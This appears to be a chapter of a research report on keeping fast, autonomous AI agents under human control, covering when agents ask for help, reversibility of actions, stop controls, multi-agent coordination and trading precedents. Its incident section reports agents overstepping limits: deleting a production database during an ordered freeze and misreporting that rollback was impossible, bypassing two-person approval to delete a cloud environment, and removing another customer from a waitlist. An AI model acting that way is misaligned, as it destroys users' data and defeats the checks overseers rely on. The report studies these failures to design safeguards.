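An agent that can't check its own answer can still help by recognising that it needs to ask someone else. Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks, but an agent also has to ask the right ones. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks, made three to five details in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and gave agents a tool for asking about them.

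With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to notice missing information and ask for it, it completed 39%, the best result of the four models. On the programming tasks, the models completed 67% to 85% with full information and less than 10% when they had to ask. The GPT models asked about only 14% to 27% of the gaps and guessed the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more of the gaps in the database tasks, but nearly two thirds of its questions there were irrelevant.

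The test is harsh because an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task. Developers have also replaced these models since. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and its improvement on one kind of task carried over to the other. Poor judgement about when to ask may therefore come partly from how developers train agents.

An agent that meets an obstacle can also keep trying when it should stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calls this over-persistence and distinguishes it from handing over a problem that the agent could have solved. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it deleted a storage volume instead of reporting the credential mismatch.

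An agent saves time by getting help early. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a small model estimates its chance of success as it writes, using signals such as the uncertainty of each next-word prediction. If the estimate falls too low, it stops and hands the task to a stronger model. In a test on 257 programming tasks, the small model solved 62% alone and the stronger one 81%. Together they solved 75%. The small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through, and the pair produced no more text in total than the small model working alone. Waiting for the small model to finish before deciding took about 40% more text for the same accuracy.

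Early estimates are poor. The estimate ranked a future success above a future failure 51% of the time at the start and 76% by the end. An agent in a hurry has to decide using the early, less accurate estimate. The models were also very small, and they handed over to a stronger model. That is much faster than waking an engineer, but the stronger model would also lack information about the new backup service.

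### Why confident errors do the most harm

An unsure agent can ask, run a test or slow the transfer while it finds out more. If the agent is confidently wrong, it does none of these things, so every safeguard that depends on its doubt fails at the same time.

In a simulation in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% when 30% of the junior agent's failures gave off the same signals as successes. The agent also escalated a smaller share of cases, down from 47% to 37%, so a manager who only counted escalations would have thought it was improving.

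A deadline makes this worse because the harm happens before anyone reviews the decision. Suppose that at 3 a.m. the agent is certain that a real theft is a harmless backup. If it may act on its certainty, it ignores the transfer and the company gets 0 points, while the engineer's decision would be worth 95. If the agent has to ask first and wait up to seven minutes, the expected value is 40, because the engineer has about an even chance of replying in that time. If it has to limit the traffic and wait up to 35 minutes, the expected value is about 78, almost as high as the 80 points on an ordinary night.

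The company gets this protection only if the rule applies no matter how sure the agent is. The agent could add precautions when it has doubts, such as calling the engineer earlier, but it could never skip one because it felt confident. The rule would wake the engineer on many nights when the agent was right, and too many of these calls would make the engineer slower to reply. The company would have to decide before an alarm goes off which servers and transfers the rule covers, and limit it to those where a mistake would be serious.

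## Can a fast action be stopped or undone?

When an agent is confidently wrong and nobody replies in time, the company can only stop the action or undo it afterwards. All three views rely on one of these being possible. Supporters of prior approval let an agent slow down a server without approval because an engineer can lift the restriction in a minute. Supporters of bounded authority use reversibility to decide what belongs in the action envelope. Supporters of machine speed want engineers to check the agent's work in the morning, which helps customers only if the engineers can still fix its mistakes.

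### What makes an action reversible

As Safin and Balta noted, whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it already has the authority to do so, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A backup of customer records therefore cannot undo a leak, because the thief still has a copy.

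Whether a disconnection can be undone also depends on what the machine does and how long it has been offline. If the agent disconnects a test machine by mistake at 3 a.m., an engineer can reconnect it at 9 a.m. with nothing lost. If the same command disconnects a server that shows nurses which drugs their patients need, an engineer can reconnect it just as easily, but can't undo a missed dose. That outage might be harmless if it lasts a minute but fatal if it lasts an hour.

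Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much autonomy to allow for each. The examples here are from the 3 a.m. case:

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Read the server's logs | Act alone |
| Restorable | Edit a private settings file after saving a copy | Act, then tell someone |
| Compensable | Rent extra capacity that the company can cancel for a fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
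| Hard to recover | Disconnect the server | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Email customers about a data breach | Never act alone |

They count any change to a system's availability as hard to recover from, so by default the agent would have to ask before disconnecting even a test machine. A company can move an action to a lower class by recording a reason. That move would be easy to justify for the test machine but very hard to justify for the hospital's server.

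People may disagree about which class an action belongs in. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft class labels for 536 tools. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the draft labels only about half the time. When Sufi disagreed, it was nearly always to put the tool in a more serious class. Because there was only one reviewer, these ratings can't show which labels were right.

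The labels also make irreversible actions look common. The draft labels 57% of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible, while Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. Both figures can be right, because agents may rarely use those tools, and the draft counts any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible.

### Methods and their limits

Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state, works well for undoing an action if nothing else has changed since the copy was saved. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when somebody else edits a file after the agent does. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erased the other person's work in all eight tests. A program that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file for a person to resolve when they were on the same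 line.

Snapshots become less useful as time passes, because restoring one erases everything recorded since it was taken. Suppose a car-rental company takes 40 bookings an hour, and an engineer discovers at 8 a.m. that an AI agent damaged the database at 3 a.m. Restoring the 3 a.m. snapshot would lose 200 bookings. The company also has to keep its snapshots where the agent can't delete them, which PocketOS had not done.

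Software can stage a change, preparing it without putting it into effect. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent writes a pending case note that a caseworker can amend before submitting it. Reversing a submitted filing would take a formal cancellation or an appeal. Software can also stage a deletion by moving the files to a backup and erasing them a week later. Staging is probably the best protection against an agent's own mistakes, but it doesn't help in an emergency, because a disconnection that hasn't taken effect doesn't slow a thief.

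A compensating action counteracts an earlier action without erasing it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. The recipients have still read the notification, and some may have acted on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that companies decide in advance which actions they can compensate for and require explicit authorisation for the rest.

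Compensation can also cause new errors. Suppose the agent refunds a customer, the bank makes the payment, and the network drops the confirmation. An agent that simply tries again pays the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on faults like this in 12 office and cloud tasks. The agents completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered from a lost confirmation in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply retried the action duplicated it in 53% of trials.

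The main study used small models far weaker than current ones, although tests on commercial models showed a similar gap. Much of the problem was in the services the agents used. An agent can attach a unique label to each request so that the service can recognise and ignore repeats. This prevented every duplicate on the three tasks where the service supported such labels, but had no effect where the service ignored the labels.

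A company can also make a restriction expire unless somebody renews it, as in the earlier plan for the server. The timer has to run outside both the agent, which might crash, and the disconnected server, which might not receive an instruction to reconnect. Expiry can't undo the loss of service to customers in the meantime.

A stop command can prevent further harm, but it can't undo harm already done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that Summer Yue's agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer. The paper's other examples suggest that a stop control should work from outside the conversation with the agent. In one, an Alexa speaker started playing loud music at 2 a.m. in an empty flat in Germany, and the police had to go in and unplug it because its owner couldn't stop it by phone. The equivalent for the agent guarding the server would be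 to end its process or cancel its credentials, neither of which requires the agent to cooperate.

Stopping an action can also do harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. An agent moving customer records between two databases is more like the plant. If someone stops it after it has deleted the old copies but before it has finished writing the new ones, the unwritten records are lost. The agents in *UndoBench* also recovered badly when a fault interrupted a change halfway through.

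### Undo in agents that repair cloud systems

The best evidence that undo helps agents comes from Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*. Stratus is a group of agents that finds and repairs faults in cloud systems without human help. Before each repair it records the state of the system, and it then runs up to 20 commands. It measures how bad things are before and after:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

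Stratus scores the severity of a system's problems, weighting each by how much it matters. If severity is no higher after a repair than before, Stratus keeps the repair. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last, and Stratus tries something else. Only one agent may change the system at a time. Stratus also refuses actions it cannot undo, and moves files to backup storage instead of deleting them.

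Chen and colleagues tested three versions on 13 simulated faults, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes |
| Try another without undoing the failed one | 3 of 13 | 20 minutes |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying barely helped unless Stratus first undid the failed repair, probably because each failure left the system in a worse state. Thirteen faults are too few to measure the benefit precisely. On a second set of 18 faults, Stratus repaired half, but in eight cases it had found that restarting the failed component made the simulated fault disappear. Restarting wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

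The undo guarantee covers only the state Stratus leaves the system in. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bad repair doubles the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. They call the rise hidden because the other agents never see it, but customers would notice the worse service. Chen and colleagues also concede that perfect undo is hard when a change affects an application's own data or an outside system.

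At 3 a.m., 13.5 minutes would use up two thirds of the time budget. Stratus's rule could also make the wrong choice during a data theft. A server that is leaking data may otherwise be working normally, so disconnecting it breaks service commitments and makes one more machine look unhealthy. Unless the alert about the leak has enough weight, the severity rises and the undo agent reconnects the server, which lets the theft resume. Automatic undo needs a measure of harm that includes the harm the agent is trying to prevent.

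*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested Stratus again on 90 harder problems, with the newer model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stratus repaired 78.5% of them, the best result of any agent, which Clark and colleagues credit to its ability to undo and retry. But Claude Code, a general coding agent running the same model, repaired 75.6%, and they didn't test Stratus without undo this time. Undo may help much less with a better model.

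Clark and colleagues added brief, unrelated faults in the background, like the many that occur on a real company's network at night. Stratus fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. All the agents tended to chase the first plausible fault they saw, so that tendency doesn't explain why Stratus was affected more. An unrelated fault may have raised the severity just after a good repair and led Stratus to undo it, but nobody has tested this.

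*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it looked for, and that the ability to undo effects outside the agent's own memory was even rarer. According to the review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the evidence for practices such as rollback in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with only one study of agents in real use.

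### Three incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, so there was no time pressure. But the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had the access it needed to break it. No barrier separated the agent's workspace from the live database. Replit's chief executive said the company had begun to add one after the incident.

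Lemkin posted that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that it worked when he tried it. An agent can therefore be wrong about whether its own action can be undone. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly treats a deletion as reversible has less reason to avoid it. The company should practise restoring its database before letting an agent act on it, to check that restoration works.

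In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro interrupted a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that an engineer had assigned Kiro to fix a bug, and that Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the service's environment. Amazon normally required two people to approve such a change, but Kiro had inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule.

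Amazon blamed user error. It said that the engineer's role had misconfigured access controls, that any developer tool could have caused the same problem, and that the interruption affected only a service customers use to track their spending. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation, but it is largely right about the access controls, and Kiro should have had its own, narrower permissions. Misconfigured access doesn't explain why Kiro chose to delete a whole environment to fix a bug, which a careful engineer would probably not have done even with the same access.

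Nothing in these accounts suggests that the bug was too urgent for a second person to review the fix. The incident also shows that a reversible action can still be disruptive. Amazon restored the service, but reversing the deletion took 13 hours, which is a long outage for anyone who needed the service that day.

The third incident did much less damage but was harder to reverse. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. Popular classes fill up quickly, so the booking was somewhat urgent, but missing one is not serious harm.

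The user's agent should have been able to change only the user's own bookings, and the gym's software should have refused any request to alter another member's place. ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but most people would have thought booking a gym class was low-risk. Its advice to review an agent's actions on other companies' services would have helped more, but only if the approval request mentioned the other member.

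In each case, somebody could have set the missing limit without slowing down any urgent work. The incidents are good evidence for limits on access, but they reveal little about emergencies because none of these agents was trying to prevent serious harm before a deadline.

### What incident records show

Two 2026 studies look for patterns across many more cases. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University read 695 reported incidents from two public collections and identified 12 kinds of failure. They counted an incident as high-autonomy if the agent led the work and people only delegated, approved or watched. Three of the 12 kinds concern stopping and undoing, and an incident could involve more than one:

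| Failure | High-autonomy incidents (242) | Low-autonomy incidents (453) |
|---|---|---|
| People could see the problem but had no time to stop it | 54 (22%) | 6 (1%) |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over control failed | 17 (7%) | 25 (6%) |
| Those affected could not undo the harm or get it put right | 20 (8%) | 22 (5%) |

The large difference in the first row fits the idea that autonomous agents often finish before anyone can react. The researchers draw no conclusion from the sizes of these differences, because journalists and volunteers decide which incidents the collections include. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly more recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

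Perez asked what had stopped the AI system in each of 1,213 incidents from one of the same collections, the AI Incident Database. Nothing had stopped it in 80% of them. Something stopped the system in 32% of incidents with agentic systems and 18% of those with non-agentic tools, and the difference remained after Perez allowed for the type of harm.

Perez's data don't show that people can stop a third of runaway agents in time, because they include driverless cars and patrolling robots, and most of the stops were decisions by companies, courts or regulators. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, for example, counts as a stop even though one of the cars had already killed a pedestrian. A technical cutoff, the kind of stop a company needs when an agent fails overnight, acted in real time in only 32 incidents, fewer than 3% of the total.

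Perez also looked at cases where a stop was possible but nobody had provided for one. For AI systems in general, the legal or institutional authority to stop them was usually missing. For agentic systems, the technology to do so was missing in 30 of 35 cases, but only six of those 30 involved software agents.

The classifications are somewhat uncertain too. Two AI models sorted the incidents, and they agreed on what had stopped the system about 80% of the time. They agreed less often on how autonomous the system was, and the comparison between 32% and 18% depends on that judgment. Perez himself settled the disagreements about agentic systems. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed the classification of five.

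Incident records show that a failure can happen and how it happened. A company could go through the 12 kinds of failure and ask how its own agent would avoid each one. The records can't show how often agents fail, because nobody reports the runs in which nothing went wrong. If one agent causes ten reported incidents in a million tasks and another causes five in a thousand, the first has more incidents on record, but its incident rate is 500 times lower. Successful stops may also go unreported, so the records probably make stopping look less effective than it is. The two studies also share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate records.

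Better records would help with some of this. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, neither collection records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after a person's last input, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. A company can record all of these for its own agents, including in cases where an engineer stopped the agent in time.

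## Do agents working in parallel stay under control?

Most of the incidents so far involved one agent making one bad decision. Companies increasingly run agents in groups because a group can finish sooner, which matters a lot when there are twenty minutes to act. But a group takes more actions than one person can follow, and its members can interfere with each other even when each does its job well.

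### How a lead agent divides the work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a common arrangement. A lead agent plans how to handle a request and starts three to five subagents, each with instructions for one part of the task. The subagents search at the same time, in separate conversations, and send back short findings. The lead agent combines these and either starts more subagents or finishes. Working in parallel cut the time for complex research by up to 90%. On Anthropic's own research test, a group scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. The groups also used roughly four times as much text, which probably explains much of the gain.

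Groups of agents have grown since then. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, one session can now run tens to hundreds of subagents, using a program that Claude writes for the job.

However many agents there are, some steps still have to happen in order. Suppose the agent guarding the server has ten logs to search, at two minutes each, and also needs two minutes to plan and two to combine the results and decide. Alone, it takes 24 minutes, and the customer records are gone after 20. With ten subagents, the searches take two minutes in total and the whole job takes six. Ten subagents have therefore made the work only four times as fast, and no number of them could bring it below the four minutes of planning and deciding. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

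speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Here s is the share of the work that must run in order (4/24, or one sixth) and n is the number of agents. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) applies the law to AI agents and cites experiments in which adding agents, from two up to eight, saved less and less time.

The slowest subagent can also delay the whole job. Anthropic's lead agent waited for the whole batch to finish and couldn't redirect subagents while they worked. If one of the ten searches took ten minutes, the job would take fourteen. The lead agent could decide with nine findings instead, but the only mention of the new backup service might be in the missing log.

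### When more agents help

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on the same computing budget, across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. On financial analysis, groups with a lead agent scored 80.8% higher than single agents, because one subagent could read company filings while others looked at regulation and operations. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of group scored lower than single agents, by 39% to 70%. A single agent crafted an item in three steps, while a group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Averaged across all combinations, groups scored almost the same as single agents (−0.3%).

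Kim and colleagues also estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold when subagents worked without checking, but only 4.4-fold when a lead agent checked their work. These figures measure extra work caused by poor coordination. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from about 53% for single agents to 63% for unchecked groups. Groups with a lead agent failed about as often as single agents.

They suggest a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether the best group would help in 15 of 16 further cases, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker when the analysis accounts for results from the same test being related. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested this rule on simulated customer service with six small models, most of them newer. One agent talked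 to the customer, another operated the database and a third advised on company policy. The group did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the comparisons used for the main analysis, it scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the group scored 13 and 22 points lower.

The policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which matters to anyone who hopes that agents will keep each other in check. The group more often ran out of budget or failed to act. But it was badly built, since its lead agent couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and a better-built group might do well.

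Larger groups can also waste more effort. When *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled the number of agents from 10 to 20, most models completed more tasks, but the efficiency of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2%. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the least text when there were about eight agents. That study measured text use while agents built applications, so it doesn't show that eight is the right number for an emergency.

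For the server at 3 a.m., these results favour using subagents to read and a single agent to act. Subagents can search separate logs independently, but deciding what to do depends on the findings from all the logs.

### Changes that collide

Sometimes several agents do have to make changes at once, often because they belong to different people. Suppose a security agent slows the server's traffic to contain a theft, and a maintenance agent meant to keep the service fast notices the slow server and removes the restriction. Both agents have done what their owners asked, but the theft returns to full speed.

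Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied this problem with pairs of programming requests. Some pairs conflicted, so that each request called for a different change to the same code. Others had to fit together, for example because one agent's code had to use what the other's produced. A pair counted as a success only if the final program satisfied both requests. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs were:

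| How the work was done | Conflicting requests | Requests that had to fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent handles both | 62% | 86% |
| A lead agent gives each to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents take turns, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| In parallel, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| In parallel, able to send messages | 20% | 63% |

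Being able to message each other barely helped the agents. They usually wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. In 58% of the failures on conflicting requests, each agent's work passed its own tests and only the combination failed, so checking each agent separately would have missed the problem.

Having the agents take turns solved most of the problem with about the same amount of computing, but lost the time saved by working in parallel. A lead agent that knew both requests did about as well. This is useful for a company whose agents all report to one lead agent, but not much use when the security and maintenance teams each run their own agents.

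Another option is to schedule the work so that conflicts can't happen. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) used nine scripted scenarios to compare this with a program that warned agents about conflicts. One scenario succeeded without coordination, four with warnings, and all nine with scheduling. Warnings worked when one agent acted after another, but when agents acted at the same moment, the warning always came after the change.

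Changes made by different agents sometimes clash without producing any warning. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one agent speeds up a shop's website by keeping a temporary copy of each price. The agent makes the existing update function clear the copy whenever a price changes. Another agent adds a way to update many prices at once, but it writes straight to the database and doesn't clear the copies. The two changes merge without a conflict, but when a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, customers still see 100.

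This kind of failure happened in 97% of runs on tasks built to provoke it. It happened in one run out of 834 on pairs of real changes that developers had already reviewed, probably because the developers had made those changes compatible. Nobody knows how common it is before review, which is the case that matters for an agent acting alone at night. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 79.4% of the agent-written changes in one large collection were open at the same time as another agent's change, so there are many opportunities for this failure.

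### One wrong assumption, many agents

A group of agents can also fail because its members agree. If the lead agent tells ten subagents that an intruder has entered the network, each will search its log for signs of one, and some will find activity that looks suspicious. The lead agent then has several reports that seem to confirm its own guess.

Suppose each subagent wrongly reports a theft 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the ten will be wrong about once in 360,000 nights. If all the errors come from one shared assumption, the majority will be wrong one night in twenty, as often as a single agent. Real groups fall somewhere in between, but copies of one model with the same instructions are probably closer to one night in twenty. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a group can spread one model's error through several roles,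 and says groups are easiest to justify when their members really differ, for instance in permissions or sources of information. The lead agent could at least ask some subagents to look for a harmless explanation.

Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, as with the five subagents that could each spend £500. Suppose each of ten agents may move its own server's customers to a shared backup machine, which can handle three servers' worth. The first three moves are safe, but the fourth overloads the machine, and everyone who moved there loses service. A limit of three moves for the whole group would prevent this.

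### Twenty agents and one overseer

A person supervising many agents can be overwhelmed even if every question is easy. Suppose twenty agents each ask one question every ten minutes, and the overseer needs one minute per answer. The agents ask 120 questions an hour, but the overseer can answer only 60. After an hour, 60 questions are waiting and a new one must wait an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 480 are waiting.

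If each agent instead stops until it gets its answer, the queue can never exceed twenty, but the agents spend about half their time waiting, so the company gets the work of about ten agents while paying for twenty.

The company would have to cut the number of agents to eight, or cut the number of questions by 60%, to keep the overseer busy only 80% of the time. That would leave some slack for questions that arrive in bunches. Supporters of the three views would make these cuts differently.

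Requiring a person to approve every high-impact action would mean limiting the number of agents or hiring more overseers. Twenty agents would need at least three overseers, because two would have no slack. Some companies can afford that, but a business that wants hundreds of subagents can't meet the requirement unless very few of their actions are high-impact. Approving the lead agent's plan instead of each action would help.

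Bounded authority works better for parallel agents under ordinary conditions, because an agent that stays within its limits doesn't need to ask for permission. In an emergency, however, the same event may push all the agents past their limits at once. If twenty questions arrive together at 3 a.m. and each takes a minute to answer, the last agent waits twenty minutes, and by then the thief has finished. The lead agent should therefore merge questions about the same event into one, and each agent needs a holding action it can take while it waits.

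Letting agents act at machine speed removes the queue at night, but engineers then have to review the actions in the morning. If those twenty agents each take one action every ten minutes for eight hours, they take 960 actions. Reviewing them at a minute each takes sixteen hours, so the engineers would fall another working day behind every day. In practice they would check a sample, or use another AI model to select what they read. That may be reasonable, but it is much weaker oversight than the promise that people will review what the agents did.

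### The Flash Crash

Fast automatic systems have been reacting to each other in financial markets for decades. The programs in the next two cases were not AI agents in the modern sense, but regulators investigated both cases in unusual detail.

*Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the two main US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, describes the first case. On a day when markets were already nervous, a fund manager used a program to sell a large number of E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to account for 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster.

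FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's timeline. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy SPY, a fund that follows the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and prices began to recover, even though the program kept selling until 2:51.

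CME Group (2010) credits the recovery to the pause, which let traders enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds is too short for almost anyone to work out why a market is collapsing, so the pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to each other. This is only one event, and prices might have recovered anyway. The pause covered only one market, and at about 2:45 a second crisis began in individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a penny.

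Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that stop trading in an individual share for several minutes after a sharp move, which is long enough for a person to look at the news and decide whether the price makes sense. The regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well, but according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee warned that five seconds could be too short after a major news event.

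### Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a software failure at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, on 1 August 2012. Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and that function was still on the eighth server. The old function no longer counted the shares it had bought or sold, so it did not stop trading on its own, and nobody paused the programs.

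When the market opened, 212 small customer orders reached that server. It sent out millions of orders in response, and over about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Each order looked ordinary, but the trades left Knight with about $6.65 billion of positions it didn't want. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

People had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, which the unwanted positions would have passed within a second at their average pace, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and lagged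 when trading was heavy.

Knight's engineers then tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system.

Knight is strong evidence against relying on a human monitor, because its staff were awake, at work and looking at the right account. An automatic limit on the total would have stopped the orders almost immediately. But the SEC also says that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the incident. Nobody was in a hurry when the first technician missed the server, so Knight is also good evidence for requiring a second person's approval before an automatic system starts work.

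### AI agents in trading

If many firms run similar AI models, their agents could make the same trade at the same time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) said that widespread use of similar AI could lead firms to take similar positions and make a shock worse. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reported that AI risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and that the committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests will focus on this kind of herding.

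In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also asked whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

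Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers interprets the speech as a possible shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. So far these are questions and experiments, and the Bank has not proposed a specific limit for trading agents.

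### When nobody can call a halt

An exchange can pause all trading at once because every order passes through it. A company can pause its own agents the same way if they all act through one gate. If the agents together exceed some limit, such as three disconnected servers in ten minutes, the gate could automatically stop new changes and wake the engineer. Such a pause would have been very useful at Knight.

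Pausing the company's agents doesn't work against a thief, who has no reason to stop when they do. The nearest equivalent to a trading halt is disconnecting the server.

A pause can even help an attacker. If the thief knows that three disconnections freeze the company's agents, the thief can stage false alarms on three unimportant servers and then copy customer records from a fourth. The company should design the pause so that existing restrictions stay in place and one agent can still slow a server's traffic while the others are stopped.
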